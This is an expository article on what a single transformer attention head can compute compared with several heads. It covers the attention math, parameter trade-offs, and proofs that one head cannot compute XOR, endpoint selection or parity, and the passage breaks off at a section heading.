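# Single-head attention in transformers: what one head can compute, learn and reveal

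## What one attention head computes and what several add

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models. Its distinctive operation is attention, which updates the vector at one position in a sequence with a weighted average of vectors from other positions. An attention head performs this operation. Most transformers run several heads in parallel in every layer. The original 2017 transformer had eight per layer, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 96. Single-head attention uses only one head per layer, and comparing it with the usual arrangement can show what the extra heads contribute.

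Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The length of this vector, d, is the model width, which was 512 in the original transformer. Many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone does not account for order. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, proves that without position information, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way.

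From there on, each position has a running vector of length d. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector as a communication channel and call it the residual stream. Each part of the model reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. A standard layer writes to it twice. Attention comes first, followed by a feed-forward network, a small neural network that acts on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, a language model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. (Transformers also rescale the stream at each layer, a step called layer normalization, which most mathematical analyses of attention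 leave out.)

### Scaled dot-product attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and, with it, scaled dot-product attention. A head of this type has three learned matrices, which turn the vector $x_i$ at each position into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query belongs to the position that receives information. The keys and values belong to the positions that supply it, and every position has all three vectors because it can act in either role. Queries and keys have the same length, $d_k$, which is the head size. The head then computes a score for every pair of positions, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values:

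$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The middle formula is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and the weights for one query sum to one. Models that generate text from left to right set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average $r_i$ back to length d, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

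Suppose the input is "Ann thanked Bob" and the head computes its output at "thanked", without a mask, so it can attend to both names. The head size is 4, and the values have length 2 to keep the arithmetic short. The query at "thanked" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.7054 | (10, 0) |
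| thanked | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0351 | (2, 2) |
| Bob | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.2595 | (0, 10) |

The exponentials sum to 28.47, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The output is 0.7054 × (10, 0) + 0.0351 × (2, 2) + 0.2595 × (0, 10), or about (7.12, 2.67). It is mostly Ann's value with a good deal of Bob's mixed in. Such an output always lies between the values it combines, since the weights are positive and sum to one.

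Without the division by √4, the scores would be 6, 0 and 4, and the weights would be about 0.879, 0.002 and 0.119. The order is the same but the distribution is sharper, and the effect grows with head size. Vaswani and colleagues explain why in a footnote. They assume that the components of the query and the key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of one query component and one key component then has mean 0 and variance 1 × 1 = 1. The dot product is the sum of $d_k$ such products. They are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the dot product has variance $d_k$. Its standard deviation, $\sqrt{d_k}$, is 8 for a head of size 64 and about 22.6 for one of size 512.

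Raw scores that far apart put nearly all the weight on one position. If two scores differ by 20, one weight is about 485 million times the other. Learning then stalls because there is almost no gradient to move the weight elsewhere. The derivative of a weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is close to zero when α is close to 0 or 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance of the scores back to 1 at any head size.

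The argument is a heuristic. Vaswani and colleagues wrote only that they "suspect" large dot products caused unscaled attention to do poorly at large head sizes in earlier work. The independence assumption is also more plausible for an untrained head than for a trained one, since a head is useful only if its queries come to match some keys better than others. Still, the scaling matters when comparing one wide head with several narrow ones, because without it the wide head would start training with much more extreme scores.

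### Several heads in one layer

With h heads, a layer carries out this computation h times in parallel, each time with separate matrices. It then joins the h results end to end and multiplies the long vector by a single output matrix:

$$\text{MultiHead}(x)_i = \left[\, r_i^1,\; r_i^2,\; \dots,\; r_i^h \,\right] W_O$$

Written like this, the heads look like parts of one mechanism that the output matrix blends together. But Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula is equivalent to a plain sum. Cut $W_O$ into h horizontal blocks, one for each head, and ordinary matrix multiplication gives

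$$\left[\, r_i^1,\; \dots,\; r_i^h \,\right] \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^h \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{c=1}^{h} r_i^c\, W_O^c$$

Joining the heads' outputs and multiplying by the output matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own rows of the matrix and adding the results. For example, if two heads produce one number each, 3 and 5, and the output matrix has the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), then multiplying the joined vector (3, 5) by the matrix gives (3, 5, 11). Multiplying each number by its own row gives (3, 0, 6) and (0, 5, 5), which add up to the same vector. Programmers prefer the joined version because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones.

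The same kind of regrouping simplifies the inside of a head. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j \,(W_V W_O)$$

The four matrices of a head act only in pairs. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head built on $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ the QK circuit and the part built on $W_V W_O$ the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines how much weight each position receives, and the OV circuit determines what a position contributes when it receives weight. Both products are d × d matrices, but their ranks cannot exceed the lengths of the head's key and value vectors, respectively, so a narrow head has a low-rank QK circuit.

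In a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, multiplying a head's QK and OV matrices by the model's input and output embedding matrices gives two tables. The QK table lists how strongly any token attends to any other. The OV table lists how attending to a given token changes the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model through these tables to knowing how to query a large database.

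The tables also show a limitation of a single head. Suppose a head attends to an earlier "keep" from "in" to raise the probability of "mind" (as in "keep in mind"), and from "at" to raise the probability of "bay" (as in "keep at bay"). The OV circuit writes the same output for "keep" whichever word the attention comes from, so the head must also raise the probabilities of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in their one-layer models. Two heads could avoid this error if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at".

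### The head as a unit of analysis

The output of an attention layer is a sum with one term per head, so a researcher can remove a head by deleting its term. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by multiplying each head's term by a variable set to 1 or 0. Heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream and none reads another's output, so removing one does not change what the others compute in that layer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) identifies this modularity as the property that makes systematic causal experiments possible.

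Current work still relies on this decomposition. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) rewrites the attention layers of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, as sums of heads and splits each head into its two circuits. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents the same decomposition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduces an interactive tool from Anthropic for inspecting individual heads in large language models.

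Heads compute independently only within a layer, though. The feed-forward network then acts on their combined output, and heads in later layers use the output of earlier heads. Training also makes heads depend on each other. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for some token simply because another head already does that job.

A single computation may be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) analyzes a model's weight matrices as collections of smaller components, each of which can span all the heads in a layer. Most components of the query and key matrices had nonzero weight in every head, and none was confined to one head. The paper treats this as only weak evidence for computation across heads, which seems right, since a component can have some weight in a head without doing anything important there. But the architecture sets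 the boundaries between heads, and a trained model need not divide its work along them.

### What "one head" can mean

The number of heads does not settle how large a model is. A head whose queries, keys and values all have length s has four matrices with d × s entries each, or 4ds parameters (ignoring the small bias terms some models add). A layer with h such heads has 4dhs. The usual convention, which Vaswani and colleagues set, is to make the heads narrower as their number goes up, with s = d/h. The count is then

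$$4 \cdot d \cdot h \cdot \frac{d}{h} = 4d^2$$

and h drops out. At a model width of 512, the attention part of a layer has 1,048,576 parameters whether it contains one head of size 512, eight of size 64 or 32 of size 16. Later models kept to the convention: BERT base, a 2018 language model from Google, divides a width of 768 among 12 heads of size 64, and GPT-3 divides 12,288 among 96 heads of size 128. The amount of arithmetic stays about the same as well.

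Adding heads does increase the number of attention patterns. Each head has its own table of weights, with one entry for every pair of positions, so a layer with eight heads produces eight tables instead of one. Storing them during training takes eight times the memory, unless the software avoids storing them. But each table comes from a QK circuit of lower rank.

"One head" can therefore mean either a single head as wide as the model or a single narrow head of the kind normally used alongside others. At width 512, the wide head has eight times as many parameters as a head of size 64. Experiments and proofs compare single-head attention with multi-head attention in several ways, and the table gives an example of each at this width.

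| Comparison | Single-head side | Multi-head side | Attention parameters | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parameters | One head of size 512 per layer | Eight heads of size 64 per layer | 1,048,576 per layer on both sides | Head size |
| Equal head size | One head of size 64 per layer | Eight heads of size 64 per layer | 131,072 against 1,048,576 per layer | Parameter count |
| Equal total number of heads | Eight layers with one head of size 64 each | One layer with eight heads of size 64 | 1,048,576 in total on both sides | Depth |

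Comparing models with equal parameter counts is useful for deciding how to divide a fixed number of parameters among heads. If the eight-head version performs better, the extra attention patterns helped more than the lower rank of each head hurt. If it performs worse, the cause may be the narrowness of the heads, so the result is little evidence about the effect of their number.

Holding head size equal avoids that confusion but gives the multi-head side more parameters. It also makes part of the answer trivial. Michel and colleagues observe that a layer with several full-width heads is strictly more expressive than a layer with one. The larger layer can reproduce anything the single head does by having its other heads output zero. This argument does not work when the heads must share a fixed width. Experiments that remove heads from a trained model also hold head size equal. Cutting a layer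 from 16 heads to one leaves a narrow head that has a sixteenth of the original attention parameters and was trained alongside 15 others.

Eight single-head layers are hard to compare fairly with one eight-head layer because they can differ in size as well as depth. Stacked heads can compute things that parallel heads cannot, because later heads can use the output of earlier ones. If every layer keeps its feed-forward network, the deeper model is also far larger. In the original transformer, each of these networks has about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as self-attention in the same layer, so eight layers would have about 16.8 million feed-forward weights, compared with 2.1 million for one. A comparison that doesn't remove or shrink these networks measures the effects of depth and size together.

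### Why one head might not be enough

Vaswani and colleagues gave a short rationale for using several heads. Attention connects any two positions in a single step, however far apart they are, but it averages information across positions, which blurs it. Several heads were meant to counteract the blur by attending to different positions at once and picking up different kinds of information from them. "With a single attention head, averaging inhibits this," they wrote. They did not prove this, but in their translation experiments the model with one full-width head did somewhat worse than the best model with several.

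Textbooks have repeated this idea, usually in linguistic terms. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that heads may specialize in different relationships between words. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* goes further and states as a theorem that several heads can represent a broader class of functions than one. It only sketches a proof, placing the two formulas side by side and describing the one with more heads as more flexible. When the parameter counts are equal, the claim requires an example of a function that several narrow heads can compute and one wide head cannot, and the sketch does not give one.

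To represent the event in the earlier example, "Ann thanked Bob", the model must collect at "thanked" both who did the thanking and who received it. One head has only one set of weights for that query. If it gives half the weight to each name, its output is (5, 5) for both "Ann thanked Bob" and "Bob thanked Ann". Adding position vectors to the tokens does not help in the first layer. The OV circuit is linear, so the average of "Ann, first" and "Bob, third" equals the average of "Bob, first" and "Ann, third". With two heads, one can put its weight on the preceding word and the other on the following word. Since each head has its own OV circuit, they can write the two names to different parts of the residual stream.

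However, one head can preserve the order with unequal weights. If the scores depend on position, the weights in the worked example give (7.12, 2.67) for one sentence and (2.67, 7.12) for the other, and a feed-forward network could learn to tell these apart. In a deeper layer, the vector at "Ann" might already represent Ann as the subject in a separate direction, so even an equal average would keep the two roles distinct. How much information one head loses by blending depends on how well the rest of the model can separate the mixture and on how many things one query has to retrieve at once.

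## What a single head in a single layer cannot compute

The limits of one head are easiest to prove when only a linear readout follows it. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) studies such a model, with one attention layer and no feed-forward network or layer normalization. The input is n bits, with one token per bit, followed by a fixed query token. The vector at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. After attention, the model computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the vector at the query position and answers 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. The model width and head size can be arbitrarily large, and all numbers are exact, so a failure cannot be due to limited size or precision.

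### One head as a ratio

Call the exponential of a position's score, before the softmax normalizes it, the raw weight of that position. Because the query never changes, the raw weight depends only on the position and on the bit there. Write $\rho_i$ for the raw weight of position i when its bit $x_i$ is 0. Changing the bit to 1 adds the same vector at every position, which adds a constant to the score and so multiplies the raw weight by a constant factor λ. Since $x_i$ is either 0 or 1, the raw weight is

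$$\rho_i \lambda^{x_i} = \rho_i \left(1 + (\lambda - 1)\, x_i\right)$$

The right-hand side is affine, meaning that it is a constant plus a multiple of the bit. The readout is linear, so applying it to each position's value before the averaging gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Each value then shrinks to a single number of the form $m_i + \beta x_i$. Multiplying this number by the raw weight produces a term in $x_i^2$, but $x_i^2 = x_i$ for a bit, so the product is affine as well. The query token adds only constants. Summing over all positions gives the head's contribution to the readout:

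$$\frac{N(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{a_0 + a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_n x_n}{c_0 + c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_n x_n}$$

The denominator D is a sum of exponentials, so it is positive for every input.

The model outputs 1 when N(x)/D(x) + t > 0, where the constant t combines the threshold with the query token's own vector in the residual stream. Since D(x) is positive, multiplying by it gives the equivalent condition N(x) + tD(x) > 0, whose left side is affine in the input bits. One head can therefore compute only linear threshold functions, which output 1 exactly when a weighted sum of the input bits exceeds a threshold.

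It can also compute all of them. Suppose the target function is 1 exactly when $\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i > 0$. Let the head give a raw weight of 1 to the query token and to every 0, and a raw weight of n + 2 to every 1. Let position i have the value $\theta_i$ whatever its bit, and let the query token have the value $(n+1)\theta_0 - \sum_i \theta_i$. The output works out as

$$\frac{\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i}{1 + \sum_i x_i}$$

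which has the sign of the target. The linear threshold functions are thus exactly what one head can compute in this setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems in the paper, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

### Majority and XOR

Majority on three bits is a linear threshold function, since the answer is 1 when $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 > 1.5$. One head can compute it by giving equal weight to the three bits and the query token, with a value of 1 for each bit that is 1 and 0 for everything else. The output is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on how many bits are 1, and a threshold of 0.375 separates the two answers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses the same kind of uniform averaging for majority on longer strings.

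XOR on two bits is 1 when the bits differ. To compute it with one head, some numbers $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would have to satisfy four conditions:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $\theta_0 \le 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $\theta_0 + \theta_1 > 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $\theta_0 + \theta_2 > 0$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 \le 0$ |

Adding the conditions for the inputs whose XOR is 1 gives $2\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 > 0$, while adding those for the inputs whose XOR is 0 gives $2\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 \le 0$. No values of $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ satisfy both, so one head cannot compute XOR, however wide it is. One head can compute all 16 functions of two bits except XOR and its negation.

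Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, describe a geometric version of the argument, which they credit to Viswanathan. Without position vectors, a head that attends only to the two bits outputs the value vector of 0 on the input 00 and the value vector of 1 on 11. On 01 or 10 it outputs a weighted average of the two, which lies on the line segment between them. A linear classifier that gives the same answer at both ends of this segment gives that answer everywhere along it, so it also gives that answer on 01 and 10.

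*How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves with an explicit construction that two heads are enough to compute XOR. In a simple version, both heads ignore the query token and use the value 1 for a one and 0 for a zero. One head gives ones nine times the raw weight of zeros, and the other does the reverse, so their outputs on a mixed input are 0.9 and 0.1. Both heads output 0 on 00 and 1 on 11. The difference between their outputs is therefore 0.8 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

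This result may explain an earlier observation that led Viswanathan and colleagues to take up their question. In a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, a linear classifier could barely recover parity from any single head's output, but it recovered parity almost perfectly from the heads' combined output. Parity is not a linear threshold function, so the result offers a reason why the model would spread the computation over several heads.

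### Selecting an endpoint

Attention in a language model mostly does retrieval, which looks very different from XOR. *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a simple retrieval task, the Endpoint Selection Problem. The task uses a directed graph, which is a set of vertices with arrows, called arcs, between some of them. The input consists of the two vertices of an arc (u, v), a selector that is either 1 or 2, and a fixed query token. The model must return u if the selector is 1 and v if it is 2. It computes a score for every vertex from the attention output and returns the vertex with the highest score.

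In the previous section's example, the arc (Ann, Bob) could stand for "Ann thanked Bob". Selector 1 would then stand for the question "Who gave thanks?" and selector 2 for "Who was thanked?" If Bob can also thank Ann, the graph contains the arcs (Ann, Bob) and (Bob, Ann), which form a cycle. Tesfaye and colleagues prove that if a graph has a cycle, one head in a single attention-only layer cannot solve the task on it, at any width or precision.

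For the two-vertex cycle, look at Ann's score minus Bob's score, multiplied by the positive denominator of the softmax. The result is a sum with one term per token, and no term depends on what the other tokens are. Let P be the total contribution of the vertex tokens when they come in the order Ann, Bob, and let Q be their total in the order Bob, Ann. (The constant contribution of the query token is part of both.) Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the contributions of the selectors. Correct answers on all four inputs require the following:

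| Arc | Selector | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ann, Bob) | 1 | Ann | $P + S_1 > 0$ |
| (Ann, Bob) | 2 | Bob | $P + S_2 < 0$ |
| (Bob, Ann) | 1 | Bob | $Q + S_1 < 0$ |
| (Bob, Ann) | 2 | Ann | $Q + S_2 > 0$ |

The conditions for the answer "Ann" sum to $P + Q + S_1 + S_2 > 0$, and those for "Bob" sum to $P + Q + S_1 + S_2 < 0$, which is the same contradiction as in the XOR argument. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, point out that with two vertices, the order of the arc is one bit, the selector is another, and the correct answer is their XOR.

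Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction. Take the arcs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a), and for each arc compare the score of its starting vertex with the score of its end. If selector 1 contributes $S_1(v)$ to the score of vertex $v$, its effects on the three comparisons are $S_1(a) - S_1(b)$, $S_1(b) - S_1(c)$ and $S_1(c) - S_1(a)$, which add up to zero. Adding the three conditions for selector 1 therefore leaves only the contributions of the arcs, whose sum must be positive. Adding the conditions for selector 2 shows that the same sum must be negative. Tesfaye and colleagues write the proof as an induction, merging two consecutive arcs into one until only a two-vertex cycle remains.

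### The best that one head can do

One head can do this if the graph has no cycles, because the vertices can then be numbered so that every arc runs from a lower number to a higher one. In the construction by Tesfaye and colleagues, both vertices of the arc get a large boost over all the others, and the vertex in the starting position gets a slight advantage. Selector 1 leaves that advantage in place, so the starting vertex is selected. Selector 2 adds a bonus that rises with the vertex number and outweighs the advantage, so the higher-numbered vertex is selected. The construction requires a model width of n + 1 for a graph with n vertices.

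When the selector is 2, the head uses a fixed ranking of the vertices instead of the direction of the arc. This gives the right answer because every arc points the same way along the ranking. For example, in a graph where people only thank their elders, the model could find the person who was thanked by picking the older of the two.

If the graph has cycles, some arcs must run against the ranking. The model still answers correctly on those arcs for selector 1 but makes a mistake for selector 2. It does best with the ranking that agrees with as many arcs as possible. These arcs form the maximum acyclic subgraph, the largest set of arcs that contains no cycle. If it has |MAS| arcs out of a total of m, the model makes m − |MAS| mistakes on 2m inputs, an error rate of

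$$\frac{m - |\text{MAS}|}{2m} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{|\text{MAS}|}{2m}$$

No one-head model can do better. The arcs for which a model answers both selectors correctly cannot contain a cycle, so there are at most |MAS| of them, and the model makes at least one mistake on every other arc. For the two-vertex cycle, the best model gets three of the four inputs right, an error of 1/4. A complete digraph has arcs in both directions between every pair of vertices. Any ranking agrees with exactly half of those arcs, so the best accuracy is also 75%, regardless of the number of vertices.

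Finding a maximum acyclic subgraph is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Deciding whether some one-head model achieves a given error is also NP-complete. Tesfaye and colleagues show that even approximating the minimum error to within a factor smaller than 1.3606 is intractable unless P = NP. They conclude that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot reliably find the best one-head model in polynomial time. These results concern the hardest graphs, and many others are easy, including complete digraphs, where every ranking is optimal.

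### How two heads select an endpoint

Tesfaye and colleagues use two heads to solve the problem on every directed graph. One head gives the start position a score of 1 and the end position a score of 0, and the other does the reverse. The query token has a score of 0 in both heads. The selector has a score of −M in the head that favors the correct position and 0 in the other head. Both heads copy only vertices to the output, so a vertex's final score is the total attention weight it receives.

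Suppose the selector is 2, so that the correct answer is v. If M = 0, each vertex receives a total weight of 0.650 and the result is a tie. As M grows, the selector's weight in the head that favors v falls towards zero, and its share goes to the remaining tokens. For very large M, the weights are as follows:

| | u | v | Selector | Query token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head favoring the start | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
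| Head favoring the end | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.000 | 0.212 |
| Total | 0.687 | 0.751 | | |

The correct endpoint scores higher, about 0.75 to 0.69. The selector has an effect here because each head has its own softmax denominator. Removing the selector from one head's softmax raises all the other weights in that head, including the weight on its favored position, and leaves the other head unchanged. With only one head, changing the denominator rescales the scores of all vertices equally, so it can't alter their order.

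This construction gives every vertex its own coordinate, so the model width is n + 3. Tesfaye and colleagues also present a version of width 5, in which the vertices are points on a circle, but the proof has a gap. With weights as close as 0.69 and 0.75, the output can point in a direction between u and v, and the model would then choose a third vertex located there. Weights that are further apart repair the proof. For instance, the selector could attract nearly all the attention of the head that favors the wrong position, so that the output comes almost entirely from the other head, which copies the correct vertex. The precision then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of vertices, as the paper states.

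### What trained models achieve

Tesfaye and colleagues also trained small attention-only models on the task. On acyclic graphs in which every pair of vertices has an arc, one-head and two-head models both scored above 98% in all reported results. On complete digraphs of 4 to 128 vertices, two-head models reached 100% at every size, while one-head models scored between about 65% and 72%, even when the model width was far larger than the number of vertices.

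For four graphs with cycles, the reported result is the best from more than 30 or more than 50 training runs. The error formula gives the limit for comparison, counting one mistake for each arc that must be removed to break all the cycles.

| Graph | Arcs to delete | Best possible with one head | Best trained one-head model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, 8 vertices | 1 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 14 vertices | 1 | 33 of 34 | 32 of 34 |
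| 22 vertices | 2 | 54 of 56 | 50 of 56 |
| Complete digraph, 8 vertices | 28 | 84 of 112 | 81 of 112 |

The one-head models fell short on complete digraphs for two separate reasons. The architecture accounted for 25 percentage points of the shortfall, and training accounted for roughly another 3 to 10. Training failed to find even one of the many good solutions, and NP-completeness does not explain that failure, because every ranking of the vertices is optimal on these graphs.

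Unlike the model in the proof, the trained models had residual connections and layer normalization. The residual connection makes no difference, since it only adds a constant vector at the query position. Layer normalization is a nonlinear step that the proof does not cover, but the one-head models in these runs evidently failed even with it.

In an appendix, Tesfaye and colleagues searched for the smallest models that solve the task on complete digraphs. One head followed by a narrow feed-forward network performed as well as two heads without one, with a similar total number of parameters. Nearly all of the models in this comparison scored 100%, and the lowest score was 98.81%. In practice, a designer could fix this weakness by adding either a second head or a narrow feed-forward network.

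### Two-hop induction

The impossibility also applies to two-hop induction, a task researchers use to study how language models pick up patterns from their input. In ordinary induction, a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In two-hop induction, the model then finds an earlier occurrence of that second token and predicts the token that followed it there.

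Tesfaye and colleagues translate endpoint selection into two-hop induction. The arc (a, b) with selector 2 becomes the sequence "1 a 2 b # 2 #". The final # appears earlier, followed by 2, and that 2 appears earlier still, followed by b, so the answer is b. If the selector in the sixth position is 1 instead, the same two steps lead to a. Only a, b and the selector vary, so the same inequalities apply as before. One head in one attention-only layer therefore cannot perform two-hop induction, whatever its width or precision.

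The known limit for ordinary induction is weaker. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. This rules out small one-layer models, but a very wide head might still succeed. Hsu and Xu prove a similar bound for a head whose output must let one linear classifier read off the smallest number in a list and another read off the largest. One head can easily do either task alone. To do both when the numbers come from a large enough range, it needs value vectors whose length or number of bits per entry grows at least as fast as the square root of the length of the list, whereas two heads need exponentially less.

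### Which assumptions matter

The results for XOR and endpoint selection hold at any width or precision, so they must depend on other features of the model, such as the linear readout. XOR only requires separating the middle of a line segment from its two ends, which a nonlinear function could do. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) points out that, with exact numbers, attention can encode the whole input in its output, and a large enough feed-forward network can then compute any function of it. However, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity on strings of every length, even with a feed-forward network.

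The proofs also need each bit to have its own token, because the vector of a single token carrying both bits could contain their XOR. The exact form of the position information does not matter. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate, arbitrary vector for every combination of token and position, and the lower bound still holds.

The argument above depends on the fixed query as much as on the linear readout. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, analyzes a head that computes its output at the last input bit, so the query depends on the input. Products of two bits can then appear in the numerator and the denominator, and the argument no longer applies. One such head can compute XOR by giving a score of 1 to a bit that differs from the one at the query position and −1 to a bit that matches it. At the second of two bits, the weight on the first is then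 0.5 if they match and about 0.88 if they differ, so a threshold between those values separates the two cases. Endpoint selection also becomes possible, as Hsu and Xu note, if the model produces its output at the selector, because the selector's own query can then pick out the right position.

Hsu and Xu correctly conclude that endpoint selection is difficult because of a specific requirement on how the model uses the head, but that requirement is realistic. A language model predicts the next word from the position of the last token, which may be a colon or a word like "the" that carries little information about what to retrieve. In a deeper model, earlier layers can bring that information to the last position before the head has to use it, but a single-layer model has no earlier layers to do this.

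## How many heads a Boolean function needs

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. Rajaraman and colleagues define its head complexity as the fewest heads a single attention-only layer needs to compute it, with no limit on width or precision. Viswanathan and colleagues use the same measure, and both papers keep the fixed query token and linear readout from the previous section. Constant functions have head complexity 0 because the threshold alone gives the answer. All other linear threshold functions have head complexity 1, and XOR on two bits has 2.

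Parity extends XOR to longer strings and is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that parity on n bits takes exactly n heads, so each additional head lets a layer compute something it could not compute before.

### Why k heads cannot compute parity on k + 1 bits

The proof extends the argument that ruled out XOR for one head. Head j again contributes a ratio $N_j(x)/D_j(x)$ of two affine expressions in the bits, with a positive denominator. The model outputs 1 when the sum of these ratios plus a constant t is positive. Multiplying the sum by all the denominators does not change its sign. With two heads, the result is

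$$F(x) = N_1 D_2 + N_2 D_1 + t\, D_1 D_2$$

With k heads, every product has k factors, and each factor contributes at most one bit to any term. After expansion, each term therefore contains at most k different bits. If the input has k + 1 bits, every term leaves out at least one.

We now add up F(x) over all $2^{k+1}$ inputs, with a plus sign if the number of ones is even and a minus sign if it is odd. With two heads and three bits, one of the terms is a multiple of $x_1x_2$. This term does not depend on $x_3$, so it has the same value on 110 and 111. These inputs have opposite signs in the sum, so their contributions cancel. The other inputs pair off in the same way. Every term leaves out some bit, so every term cancels and the alternating sum is exactly zero.

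If the model computed parity, F would be positive on every odd input and zero or negative on every even one. Each odd input would then contribute a negative term to the alternating sum, and each even input a zero or negative term, so the sum would be negative. But the sum is zero, so k heads cannot compute parity on k + 1 bits.

### Why k heads are enough for k bits

In the matching construction, the heads ignore position, so their outputs depend only on c, the number of ones. Rajaraman and colleagues choose the raw weights so that the denominator of head j is c + j. For two bits, head 1 gives each zero a raw weight of 0.5 and each one a raw weight of 1.5, which add up to c + 1. Head 2 uses the weights 1 and 2, which add up to c + 2. The query token receives almost no weight. With suitable values, the total score is

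$$1 + \frac{3.75}{c+1} - \frac{8.75}{c+2}$$

A positive score here means "even" and a negative score means "odd". Splitting the constant 1 equally between the heads gives these outputs:

| Input | c | Head 1 | Head 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 4.250 | −3.875 | 0.375 | Even |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 2.375 | −2.417 | −0.042 | Odd |
| 11 | 2 | 1.750 | −1.688 | 0.063 | Even |

On a mixed input, head 1 puts three quarters of its weight on the 1, while head 2 puts two thirds. If both heads split their weight in the same proportion, the mixed score would lie between 0.063 and 0.375, so it could not be negative.

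The formula comes from the polynomial (c − 0.5)(c − 1.5), which is positive at 0, negative at 1 and positive at 2. Dividing it by (c + 1)(c + 2) leaves these signs unchanged, and the quotient splits into a constant and two simple fractions, one for each head. For k bits, the polynomial has roots at 0.5, 1.5, ..., k − 0.5, and the quotient splits into k fractions. A model width of k + 3 is enough.

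The construction is numerically delicate, though. For ten bits, the score for an input with seven ones is only about −0.00000003, while some individual heads contribute amounts in the hundreds of thousands, so 32-bit arithmetic would lose the difference. Other constructions may have larger margins, but a proof that ten heads can represent parity does not make it likely that ten trained heads will compute it.

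### Why width and precision do not help

The lower bound holds at any width. However long the vectors are, each token has one score and, after the readout, one value, and both depend on a single bit. A wider head has more freedom in choosing these numbers, but it cannot produce a term that combines two bits. The bound also holds at any precision, because the terms cancel for any real numbers.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that k heads of width 2k + 1 can compute any Boolean function that k heads can compute at any width. For a single head, that width is 3. A head depends on the token vectors only through their inner products with two vectors, one that determines the scores and one that determines the values after the readout. With k heads, at most 2k directions in the token vectors therefore matter, and the query token needs one more.

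A similar theorem limits the number of bits each parameter needs. Its bound grows roughly exponentially with the number of heads times the input length, so it guarantees that finite precision is enough, but not that low precision is.

### Parity inside multi-hop induction

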